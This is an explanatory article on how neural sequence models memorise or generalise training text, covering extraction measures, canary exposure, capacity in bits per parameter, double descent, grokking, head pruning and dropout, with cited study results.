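# Regularisation, model capacity and corpus size as ways to make neural sequence models generalise instead of copying their training data

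## What does it mean for a sequence model to copy, and how is copying measured?

A neural sequence model is a network that assigns a probability to each possible next element of a sequence, given the elements before it. These elements, called tokens, are usually words or parts of words, but they can also be single characters or musical notes. After "Mary had a little", a good model of English gives "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one. This example comes from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an early study of how such networks store their training text. The model's probability for a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats.

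Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the text of the training corpus more probable. It does this by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over all tokens of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A token's loss is zero if the model gave it probability 1, one bit if the probability was 1/2, and about ten bits if it was 1/1,000. The loss on a sentence falls when the network learns the grammar and facts that make the sentence likely, but it can fall just as well when the network stores the sentence itself.

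For this reason, developers keep some text out of training and compute the same loss on it. Early in training, the loss on the training text and the loss on the held-out text (the validation loss) fall together. On a small corpus they soon diverge, which is called overfitting. Carlini and colleagues show one run of a large model on a small dataset in which the validation loss began to rise at the sixteenth epoch (an epoch is one full pass over the training data) while the training loss kept falling. Regularisation is any change to training meant to improve results on unseen data, and much of it was developed to remedy overfitting.

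### Three things that go by the name of copying

Overfitting is measured as the average gap between training and validation loss, so it can miss the memorisation of individual passages. A fifty-token passage makes up one part in twenty million of a billion-token corpus, and a model could store it perfectly without visibly changing either loss curve.

Verbatim memorisation, by contrast, is a property of particular passages: the model holds this paragraph or that phone number in such a way that someone can get it back word for word. Unoriginal output is different again, because it is a property of what the model generates. A model can produce stock phrases all day without reproducing any one source, and it can also hold a passage that no user ever happens to call up. (Researchers usually measure originality by the share of short word runs in the output that occur nowhere in the corpus.)

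In *The Files are in the Computer*, a paper written for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) distinguish what a model stores from what it outputs. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data when an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means. Regurgitation is when the model generates such a copy, whatever the user wanted. Extraction is the narrower case in which the user set out to get the copy and succeeded. Models memorise data in their weights during training, and regurgitation and extraction happen later, in response to a prompt. A filter that checks outputs against a list of protected works can therefore stop regurgitation without removing the memorised text from the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann give an image of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford as an example that fits none of these terms, because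 the character is recognisable but the training data contained no such picture to copy.

Machine-learning papers call it "extraction" when a researcher who already has the training text tries to make the model reproduce it. Such experiments now matter in court. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI. They report that a Munich court found a copy of song lyrics inside ChatGPT, while an English court found no copy of Getty's photographs inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. They expect the law to settle on a functional test of how easily the work can be extracted. Concern about privacy is older. Carlini and colleagues extracted credit card numbers from a model trained on the emails of the energy company Enron.

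### Extraction: greedy, probabilistic, near-verbatim

The standard test is greedy extraction. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable if the model produces it when prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data, under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. Usually the experimenter takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training corpus, prompts the model with the first 50 and checks whether the next 50 it produces all match the original. Fifty tokens are about 25 English words, longer than a typical sentence.

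An extraction rate means little without the prefix length, because longer prefixes extract more text. With a model of six billion parameters, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. They had deliberately included many heavily repeated passages in the test set, so neither figure is a rate for the whole corpus. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) also finds more extraction with prefixes of 128 tokens than with 32 in three models. It adds that seemingly unrelated choices, such as whether other retrieved text accompanies the prefix, change the result noticeably when the prefix is short and much less when it is long.

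Greedy decoding has a second weakness: it gives only a yes-or-no result, whereas deployed models mostly sample tokens at random from the distribution, so the same prompt can give different outputs. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, propose computing the probability of the true continuation directly. This takes only one run of the network over the whole 100-token passage, which gives the probability of each of the last 50 tokens given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the model, prompted with the first 50 tokens, generates the remaining 50 exactly.

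Small differences in the probability of each token have a large effect on the product. If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, sampling reproduces the whole passage 0.99⁵⁰ of the time, or about 60%. At 0.9 per token, the figure is about 0.5%. Greedy decoding would reproduce both passages every time, because the right token is always the most probable one.

The test can also miss text that the model is able to reproduce. Hayes and colleagues show a passage on which the model Pythia 12B ranks the true token first for 36 tokens of the continuation, second for the next token, and first for all the rest. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token at that one point and does not return to the passage, so the test records a failure. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produces the exact passage 16.2% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the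 probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A user who repeated this prompt would need about six attempts on average to see the passage, and would have a 95% chance of seeing it within 17.

Both tests still require an exact match, so they miss text that differs from the original by a single comma, though it is a copy by any ordinary standard. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocks every exact match with the training set. Prompts that asked for a slight change of style still made the model produce the memorised text.

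Near-verbatim extraction accepts any continuation within a small edit distance of the original, typically up to five tokens inserted, deleted or replaced out of fifty. This is easy to check under greedy decoding, which produces only one continuation. Sampling makes it hard, because the probabilities of all the acceptable variants have to be added up, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than 10¹² of them even if only two replacements are allowed. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) follow only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then sum the probabilities of the finished ones that are within the allowed edit distance. The sum is a lower bound because the search can miss acceptable variants. The method takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples,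 whereas reliable estimation by sampling alone can take 100,000.

A sentence about careless people from *The Great Gatsby* illustrates the gain from counting near matches. Llama 1 13B gives the exact continuation a probability of 0.143. Its greedy continuation has a probability of 0.148 and differs only in its closing punctuation, so the sentence doesn't count as extracted under exact greedy extraction. The near matches found by the search have a combined probability of at least 0.716.

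Cooper and colleagues sampled 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B. For the probabilistic columns, they counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001, which over 50 tokens still requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

| Share of passages extracted | Greedy decoding | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
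| Within five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The measured extraction rate for the same model and text thus differs by a factor of four depending on the criterion. Rates stayed near zero under every setting for passages written after the training data ended, so the extra matches under the looser criterion came from stored text. The gap can be wider for individual passages. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages counted as extracted only when near matches were included, and for 1,289 of them the exact wording had a probability of zero under the sampling rule. Often the near match differed from the original only by a space beside a dash.

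### Why a match is not proof

A model can predict some text without having stored it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, give the example of the string "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", which any model that has learned to count can continue perfectly, whether or not the string was in its corpus. They call this reconstruction, and distinguish it from recitation, which applies to passages with many duplicates, and recollection, which applies to rare ones. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make the same point with arithmetic, noting that a model that outputs the right value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have seen it or worked it out.

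In 2022, Carlini and colleagues tested how often a model can complete passages it hasn't trained on by giving their test passages to GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the passages.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model, collected the passages it could complete word for word, deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. This doesn't invalidate extraction as evidence of copying, because many of the deleted passages had near-duplicates that remained in the corpus. With a stricter filter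 that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. The experiment undermines the practice of deciding whether a text was "in" the corpus by searching for one exact string.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) make the GPT-2 check a general rule by running the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen and counting as memorisation only the extraction above the rate for that text. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before OLMo 2's training cutoff with 5,000 from after it. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary predictability. At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one supposedly unseen passage behind the 0.04% turned out to have been in the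 training data. These results are the best argument for the 50-token convention and a reason to distrust studies that report copying from a handful of words.

A passage with a probability of only 10⁻²¹ can be clearly above the baseline, because a model is very unlikely to generate unseen prose word for word. But generating that passage at least once with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore use "extractable memorisation" only for passages that exceed the baseline and that the model can generate in a realistic number of attempts.

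### Exposure and bits

Extraction tests only register a passage once the model can produce it. Two other measures pick up fainter traces.

Exposure works on secrets that the experimenter plants. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a corpus of financial news. Such an invented string is a canary. After training, they computed the model's probability for the sentence with every possible nine-digit number in it and sorted the list. The raw probability of the canary would say little, because it depends on the model and on how natural the sentence is; its place among strings of the same form does not have that defect. The score is

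exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

There are 10⁹ nine-digit numbers, so a canary at rank 1 has the maximum exposure, log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits. At rank 1,000, its exposure is lower by log₂(1,000), about 10 bits, which leaves about 20. Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of candidates that an attacker with access to the model would have to search. In the experiment, the canary ranked first, and the model assigned it about fifteen times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed from it by one digit.

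Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that canaries the model has not learned at all have a median exposure of about 1 bit and a mean of about 1.44, so zero is the wrong baseline. A high exposure also does not mean that the secret will appear in the output. In the experiment above, the top-ranked number began with 2, but the most probable first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed the number. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a recent canary study, measures actual recovery separately.

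Canaries show how a model treats planted strings. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues define unintended memorisation as the information a model holds about a particular sample beyond what it has learned about the source of such samples. They measure it through compression. A text to which a model gives probability p can be encoded in −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts the text well needs few bits. The measure is how many bits the model under test saves compared with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 1/4, so that the passage takes 100 bits. If the model under test gives each token a probability of 0.9, it needs about 8 bits, and the difference of about 92 bits is unintended memorisation. If the text is the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a reference model that can calculate it already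 predicts the digits, so the model under test can save almost no bits.

This measure handles the counting and arithmetic cases without a special rule, and it detects partial memorisation that extraction misses. However, its accuracy depends on the reference. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on a much wider body of data that included the samples themselves. If that model has also memorised a passage, the saving shrinks and the measure comes out too low. Random strings contain nothing general to learn and their reference is exact, so Morris and colleagues used them to estimate how many bits a network can hold in total.

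## How much can a network store, and does limiting its size make it generalise?

A network has a finite number of weights, so it can store only a finite amount of information about its training data. If the corpus contains more than that, the network can keep lowering its loss only by learning patterns that many passages share. On this reasoning, a smaller network should copy less and generalise more.

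Statistics textbooks plot error on new data against the number of parameters as a U-shaped curve. As a model gains parameters, its error first falls, because the model can express more of the real structure, and then rises, because it can also fit accidents of the sample. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote the usual corollary, that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", but large networks often reach zero training error and still generalise well.

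### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, after replacing each image's label with one drawn at random. The new labels had no relation to the images, so a network could get them right only by memorising them one by one. A network with 1.65 million parameters got all 50,000 right but did no better than chance on new images. When trained on the true labels without regularisation, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly, but it classified 86% of new images correctly.

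The network, its size and the training procedure were the same in both runs, so none of these can explain on its own why only one run generalised. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) rules out the explanation that training reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions a network could express, which would make its effective capacity far lower than its parameter count suggests. If the reachable functions were that simple, training accuracy on the random labels would have been low. The network's ability to fit these labels is less surprising given how little information they contain for a network of its size. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so the labels came to some 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter.

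Regularisation made little difference to how much the networks could memorise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels without regularisers. With dropout (setting randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step) and weight decay (shrinking every weight slightly at each step), it still fitted 91.18%. The one exception was AlexNet, an older design, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10 once Zhang and colleagues turned weight decay on. With the true labels, dropout and weight decay, together with random cropping and recolouring of the images, raised accuracy on new ImageNet pictures from 59.80% to 77.84%. So regularisers can improve generalisation a good deal while leaving a network able to memorise almost all of its training labels.

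### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues found that the U-shaped curve is only the left half of a longer one. They trained a two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits. Its first layer was fixed, so its capacity was the number of weights in the second. As they added weights, the error on new digits fell and then rose, as in the textbook curve. It peaked at 10,000 weights, one for each training example, where the network could only just fit the data and was useless as a classifier. Beyond that point the error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U. The curve is called double descent because of this second fall.

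At the peak, essentially one setting of the weights fits every example, and the network has to use it even if the resulting function is contorted. With more weights, many settings fit, and training finds the one with the smallest weights, which tends to give a smoother function. In a demonstration with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues fitted one curve with a network of 40 units and another with a network of 4,000. Both curves passed through all ten points, but the overall size of the weights, suitably scaled, was about 695 in the small network and 159 in the large one, whose curve was visibly smoother. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible, despite having more parameters.

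Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern deep networks, both as the network grows and as training continues. It can also appear when the model stays the same and the data grow. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this case. The model starts with more capacity than it needs to fit its training examples. As examples are added, its error on new data rises until it can only just fit them all, then falls.

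Sequence models can also show double descent. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) produced it in translation models trained without dropout or weight decay on a dataset cut to 200,000 sentences. Developers of large language models seldom encounter it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, possibly because those studies stop training early. Large language models also have far more training text than they could fit, so they are smaller than the size at which test error would peak.

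The second descent matters for copying because every model in it fits its training data completely. These models reach lower error on new data without storing any less about their training data.

### Counting the bits

Morris and colleagues measured how much a sequence model can store by training models on strings of random tokens. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. If a trained model could encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, the difference was the amount it had stored about that string.

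The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and each trained for a million steps. They memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of stored bits levelled off in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter in half precision, where each weight uses 16 bits of memory. One model with 1.06 million parameters stored 3.75 million bits, the equivalent of about 5,300 strings. Full precision doubles the memory for each weight, but it raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

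Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text with every duplicate passage removed. While the text fitted within the model's capacity, unintended memorisation grew with the dataset. Validation loss got worse as the dataset approached that capacity. Once the dataset exceeded it, unintended memorisation fell and validation loss improved quickly. They suggest the classical explanation, that a model with no room left for separate passages has to share information between them. The turning point depended on the model's size, as it should if this explanation is right. But they offer the explanation only as a theory, and more text also gives a model of any size better evidence about English.

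Extraction followed the same course. When the training set was very small, a 32-token prefix was enough to extract every passage. As the set grew, the extraction rate fell until it matched the rate for passages the model had never seen. Models could still retain information about their training passages when extraction failed. In some models from which no passages could be extracted, a simple test based on the loss distinguished training passages from unseen ones with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

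### Why the estimates differ

Other measurements of capacity are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, obtained about 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and counted how many bits of these facts the models had learned. Apart from the person's name, each six-sentence biography contains about 48 bits of facts. In the main experiments, the wording changed with each repetition, so the models could not simply store the text. The figure therefore measures stored facts, which Allen-Zhu and Li stress the models could use to answer questions. The models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they reached 1 bit.

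Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, went back to random data, using strings of 100 zeros and ones, and obtained 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They counted a string as memorised, and worth 100 bits, once the model predicted 90% of it correctly. This rule ignores strings that the model has partly learned and overcounts those that just pass, since 90% accuracy with evenly spread errors amounts to only about 53 bits. Training length probably matters more than the counting rule. Their 12-layer models were trained on about 50 million strings in total, compared with about 2 billion for Morris and colleagues' models, and the 12-layer models' loss was still falling slowly at the end. Some strings were also much more common than others, and the rarest appeared only about 40 times.

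In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a study of arithmetic, Song and Ye (2026) measured a figure in the same range, 0.785 bits per parameter. They gave small networks random answers to store, each containing about seven bits of information.

| Study | What the model had to store | What counted as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | Every bit saved in encoding | 3.5–3.8 |
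| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | Facts, at the accuracy reached | 2 (1 with 100 exposures) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings of unequal frequency | 100 bits per string at 90% accuracy | 0.5–1 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to arithmetic problems | Every bit saved on the answer | 0.785 |

All four are lower bounds, because each is the amount that one training procedure stored in the time allowed. A better procedure might fit more into the same weights. Morris and colleagues found that one model had stored less from their two largest datasets than from the smaller ones when training stopped, and they expected the total to keep rising with more training. I'd treat the range as roughly settled at a few bits per parameter for thorough training, and less when text is repeated only as often as ordinary text is.

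### What the average hides

A recent model cited by Morris and colleagues has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits. Spread evenly over the corpus, that is 0.002 bits per token, or a tenth of a bit for a fifty-token passage, so the model can't have memorised its whole corpus.

The model can still have memorised a great many passages, because nothing makes it spread its capacity evenly. In the compression example above, a passage the model had almost completely memorised took up about 92 bits beyond what general knowledge of the language supplied. At 92 bits each, more than 300 million passages would fit in 29 billion bits. They would make up about 0.1% of the corpus, and the average would still be 0.002 bits per token. The true number must be smaller, because the model needs much of its capacity for general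 knowledge, but the average does not limit how much it stores about any one passage.

Allen-Zhu and Li showed that models can allocate their capacity unevenly across the training data. When they mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text, the models' capacity for the useful facts, each seen 100 times, fell by a factor of 20. When they put a special token in front of the useful text, that capacity fell by only a factor of two. The models had learned to prioritise storing the useful text without being told what the token meant.

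Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection, could be extracted from a model with 6 billion parameters. That is about 8 gigabytes of text, although the model can hold only 2.7 gigabytes by the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. The two figures are compatible because general knowledge of English already predicts much of each passage, and the model needs to store a repeated passage only once.

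### Larger models memorise more, and faster

Within one family of models, the share of training data that can be extracted rises steadily with model size. Carlini and colleagues compared four models trained on the Pile, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, using a test set of heavily repeated passages. Each tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages they could extract. The GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data, showed no such growth, so the larger Pile models were not just better at guessing.

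Model size matters much less when comparing models from different families. A 66-billion-parameter model from the OPT family reproduced a smaller fraction of the Pile than a 125-million-parameter model from another family. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different mixture of text, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which of these was responsible. The training task also matters. Among passages that occurred 100 times, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next token reproduced 53.6%, while a 3-billion-parameter T5 model trained to fill in missing words reproduced 3.5%, though the two kinds of model were tested differently.

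Larger models can store more because they have more capacity, but this does not explain why they also need fewer repetitions to learn a given passage. That second advantage matters more for text that occurs only a few times. To look for the reason, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the random strings in the training data with new ones halfway through training, after 40,000 steps. Accuracy immediately dropped to chance, because the new strings could not be predicted from the old ones, but it recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new strings from a single presentation. Practice at memorising had made the models better at it, an effect Nguyen and colleagues call meta-memorisation.

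Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the different roles of two parts of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer's attention heads gather information from earlier positions in the sequence, and its feedforward layers then process that information at each position. In the one-layer models, the heads learned a general way of identifying which string was in progress, and the feedforward layers stored what came next. When the researchers restored the old feedforward weights of a model that had forgotten the first set of strings, it recalled that set at better than chance, even though its attention weights came from the end of training. They argue that a larger model learns faster because it has more heads to pass identifying information to the feedforward layers.

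Song and Ye found that the time their arithmetic models needed to memorise a dataset depended mainly on the fraction of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill. By their fitted formula, a dataset that fills 40% of capacity takes about 1,030 epochs to memorise. Doubling the model's size cuts the fraction to 20% and the time to about 110 epochs.

### Grokking as a race

If larger networks memorise faster, memorising may overtake generalising. This is one explanation of grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right long before it can handle new ones. The standard setting is modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around to 0 at a prime p. With p = 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Song and Ye trained small transformers on half of all such division problems for a given prime and tested them on the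 other half. To solve the test problems, a model has to learn a rule, because a stored table of answers would cover only the training half.

For each model size, they separately measured the memorising time, which was the number of epochs the model took to fit an equal number of random answers, and the generalising time, which was the number it took to solve 99% of the unseen problems. Both times fell as models grew, but the memorising time fell faster. In small models, the generalising time was shorter, and accuracy on the unseen problems kept pace with accuracy on the training problems. Grokking appeared in larger models, where the memorising time was shorter.

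The model size at which the two times crossed was a good predictor of the size at which grokking began. Across ten primes, the two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing. The fitted formulas also implied that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This was roughly right, as consistent grokking still occurred at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199.

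These results bear directly on the classical idea, because the data stay the same while the model shrinks. For p = 113, storing the training answers takes about 43,000 bits, or some 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. For several primes, including this one, the smallest models that solved both halves were slightly too small to store the answers. They had found a rule that took less room, as the classical argument predicts. But somewhat larger models, which had room for the answers, also learned the rule without delay. Models could therefore generalise without a shortage of capacity, as long as the rule was quicker to learn than the answers.

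It is not yet known whether the same holds for prose. One exact rule covers every case of modular division, but prose can include details that no rule will produce, such as a person's phone number. Song and Ye also had to recalibrate their predictions for each training setting, and their tests with deeper models were inconclusive.

### Ways to impose a limit

The most direct way to limit capacity is to train a smaller model, but this reduces copying only modestly relative to the loss in quality. When Carlini and colleagues drew passages uniformly from the Pile and used long prompts, they extracted about 7% from the model with 6 billion parameters and 4% from the one with 125 million. GPT-2 XL, which had not trained on the Pile, completed 2%. Cutting the model's size 48-fold therefore removed less than half of the matches. It also made the writing visibly worse. Given the start of a list of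 quotations, the smallest model kept repeating that it is a duty "to be a man of principle". By Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, halving the parameters also halves the number of facts a model can store.

Using fewer parameters at a time reduces a model's capacity only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but their capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models. Storing the weights at 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but storing them at 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

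Another approach is to remove parts of a trained model. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off attention heads in three models without retraining them. They chose the heads by searching for a set whose removal would not harm prediction on a sample of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then prompted each model with the openings of passages it was known to reproduce. The table gives the results for 50-token prompts, along with perplexity on other WikiText articles. Perplexity is a form of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

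| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity | Passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none of 1,200 | 10.08 | 4,800 |
| | 729, chosen | 9.16 | 1,103 |
| Pythia 2.8B | none of 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| | 396, chosen | 7.32 | 4,770 |
| | 396, at random | 18.30 | 4,661 |
| Pythia 6.9B | none of 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 |
| | 374, chosen | 6.73 | 4,202 |
| | 374, at random | 17.20 | 4,310 |

Copying fell by more than three quarters in all three models, and perplexity improved slightly. In the Pythia models, removing the same number of heads at random reduced copying just as much but ruined the predictions, so the careful choice of heads protected quality and did little extra against copying. (The paper also tested random removal in GPT-2 XL, but it gives identical counts for 558 and 729 heads, which suggests an error.)

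The pruned models may still store the passages. The test used greedy decoding and exact matches, so a single wrong token counted as a success for the method. Pythia 2.8B's strong preference for the right token in memorised passages weakened after pruning but was still about twice as strong as in other text, so sampling or a near-verbatim test might recover much of what the greedy test missed. In GPT-2 XL, 6% of the passages survived pruning when tested with 16-token prompts, and 23% with 50-token prompts. If feedforward layers hold the stored sequences, as Nguyen and colleagues found in their small models, removing attention heads makes the text harder to retrieve but doesn't erase it. The quality check was also narrow, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the heads to suit the benchmark they reported and did not test factual recall.

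Low-rank fine-tuning limits capacity when a developer adapts a finished model to new data. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 8 has about 65,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. Such corrections may still have room to memorise the new data, because fine-tuning datasets are small too. Corrections to 100 such matrices have 6.6 million parameters. If each parameter held even one bit, they could store about 70,000 fifty-token passages at 92 bits each, which is more than many fine-tuning sets contain. This is only a rough guide, because the capacity estimates come from models trained from scratch and may not carry over to such corrections. The limit also applies only to the new data, because the frozen weights keep whatever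 they had already memorised.

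## How does dropout work in a sequence model, and when does it help?

Dropout switches off a random part of a network at each training step, whereas shrinking the network reduces its capacity permanently. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced the method in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, and it was the standard remedy for overfitting for most of the following decade. Developers of large language models have since largely abandoned it in pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from general text. It still helps when a model is trained on the same text many times.

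### The algorithm

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, its activations, one for each of its units. During training, dropout sets each activation to zero with probability p, the dropout rate. It divides the activations it keeps by the keep probability, 1 − p:

h̃ᵢ = mᵢhᵢ / (1 − p), where mᵢ is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise.

The values mᵢ form the mask. The training program draws a new mask for each example, computes the loss with the masked network and adjusts the weights as usual. A dropped unit contributes nothing to the prediction, so that example does not change its weights. At test time the program uses every unit, without a mask or rescaling.

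Suppose a layer's activations are 2, 1, 4 and 3, and the dropout rate is 0.5. If the mask keeps the first and third, dropout divides them by 0.5, the probability of keeping an activation, and the next layer receives 4, 0, 8 and 0. A unit that adds its inputs gets 12. Under the opposite mask it gets 8. The average over all 16 possible masks is 10, which is also what the unit gets at test time from the unmasked activations. Without the division, the test-time total would be twice the training average. Hinton and colleagues instead left the activations unscaled in training and halved the outgoing weights afterwards.

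The first dropout results came from image and speech recognition. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network was 160 errors in 10,000 test images. Dropping half of the hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130. Dropping a fifth of the input pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

### Why it works

Hinton and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that dropout stops units from relying on particular partners. In an ordinary network, one unit can learn to correct the mistakes of several others, and these corrections may work only on the training data. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a unit that needs three particular partners has all of them present only one time in eight, so training favours units that are useful on their own. As evidence, they show pictures of what the first-layer units respond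 to. With dropout the pictures look like pen strokes, and without it they are hard to interpret. The pictures fit the explanation but don't measure how much the units depend on one another.

The second explanation is that dropout works like averaging the predictions of many networks. Averaging reliably reduces error on new data, but training many networks separately takes a lot of computation. A layer of N units has 2ᴺ possible masks, so dropout in effect trains a vast number of smaller networks that share their weights, and the full network approximates their average at test time.

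For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, the approximation is exact. The full network's prediction equals the geometric mean of the smaller networks' predictions, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. When the smaller networks disagree, these geometric means add up to less than 1, so rescaling raises every probability. The full network therefore gives the correct answer a higher log-probability than the smaller networks do on average.

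The averaging explanation has the better experimental support. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) found that the full network also closely approximates the geometric mean in some deeper networks. A modified procedure that used the same random masks, but did not train the smaller networks as an ensemble, did no better than ordinary training. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) compared dropout with averaging separate models that write image captions. Dropout improved test perplexity from 8.47 to 7.99, while averaging ten models trained without dropout gave 7.5. Dropout supplies only part of the benefit of averaging, because averaging still helped language models trained with dropout. Ten large models with dropout reached a perplexity of 69.5 together, compared with 78.4 for one alone.

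Dropout regularises a language model both by changing the expected training loss and by adding noise to the updates. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separated these effects by averaging each update over several dropout masks instead of using one, which reduces the noise but leaves the expected loss unchanged. Validation perplexity got worse as the number of masks rose and recovered when noise was added back to the averaged updates, so part of the benefit must come from the noise. The changed loss also matters, because even models that averaged over 32 masks overfitted less than models without dropout.

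Wei and colleagues also found that, to a good approximation, the altered loss adds a penalty for predictions that change when something disturbs the activations. The penalty gives each possible next token a weight of q(1 − q), where q is the probability the model assigns to it. The weight is 0.25 when q is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when q is 0.99. By this formula, dropout acts most strongly where the model is uncertain and weakly on tokens the model predicts with near certainty, such as those in a memorised passage. Regularisers built from these formulas could replace dropout in recurrent models and transformers without loss of performance.

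### Dropout slows memorising more than learning

Dropout can slow memorising, though Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels showed that dropout doesn't make it impossible. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10 with random labels and, separately, with the true ones. They tried dropout, weight decay and several kinds of added noise, each at a range of strengths. For each regulariser, they compared how well the network fitted the random labels by the end of training with how well it classified new images after training on the true labels.

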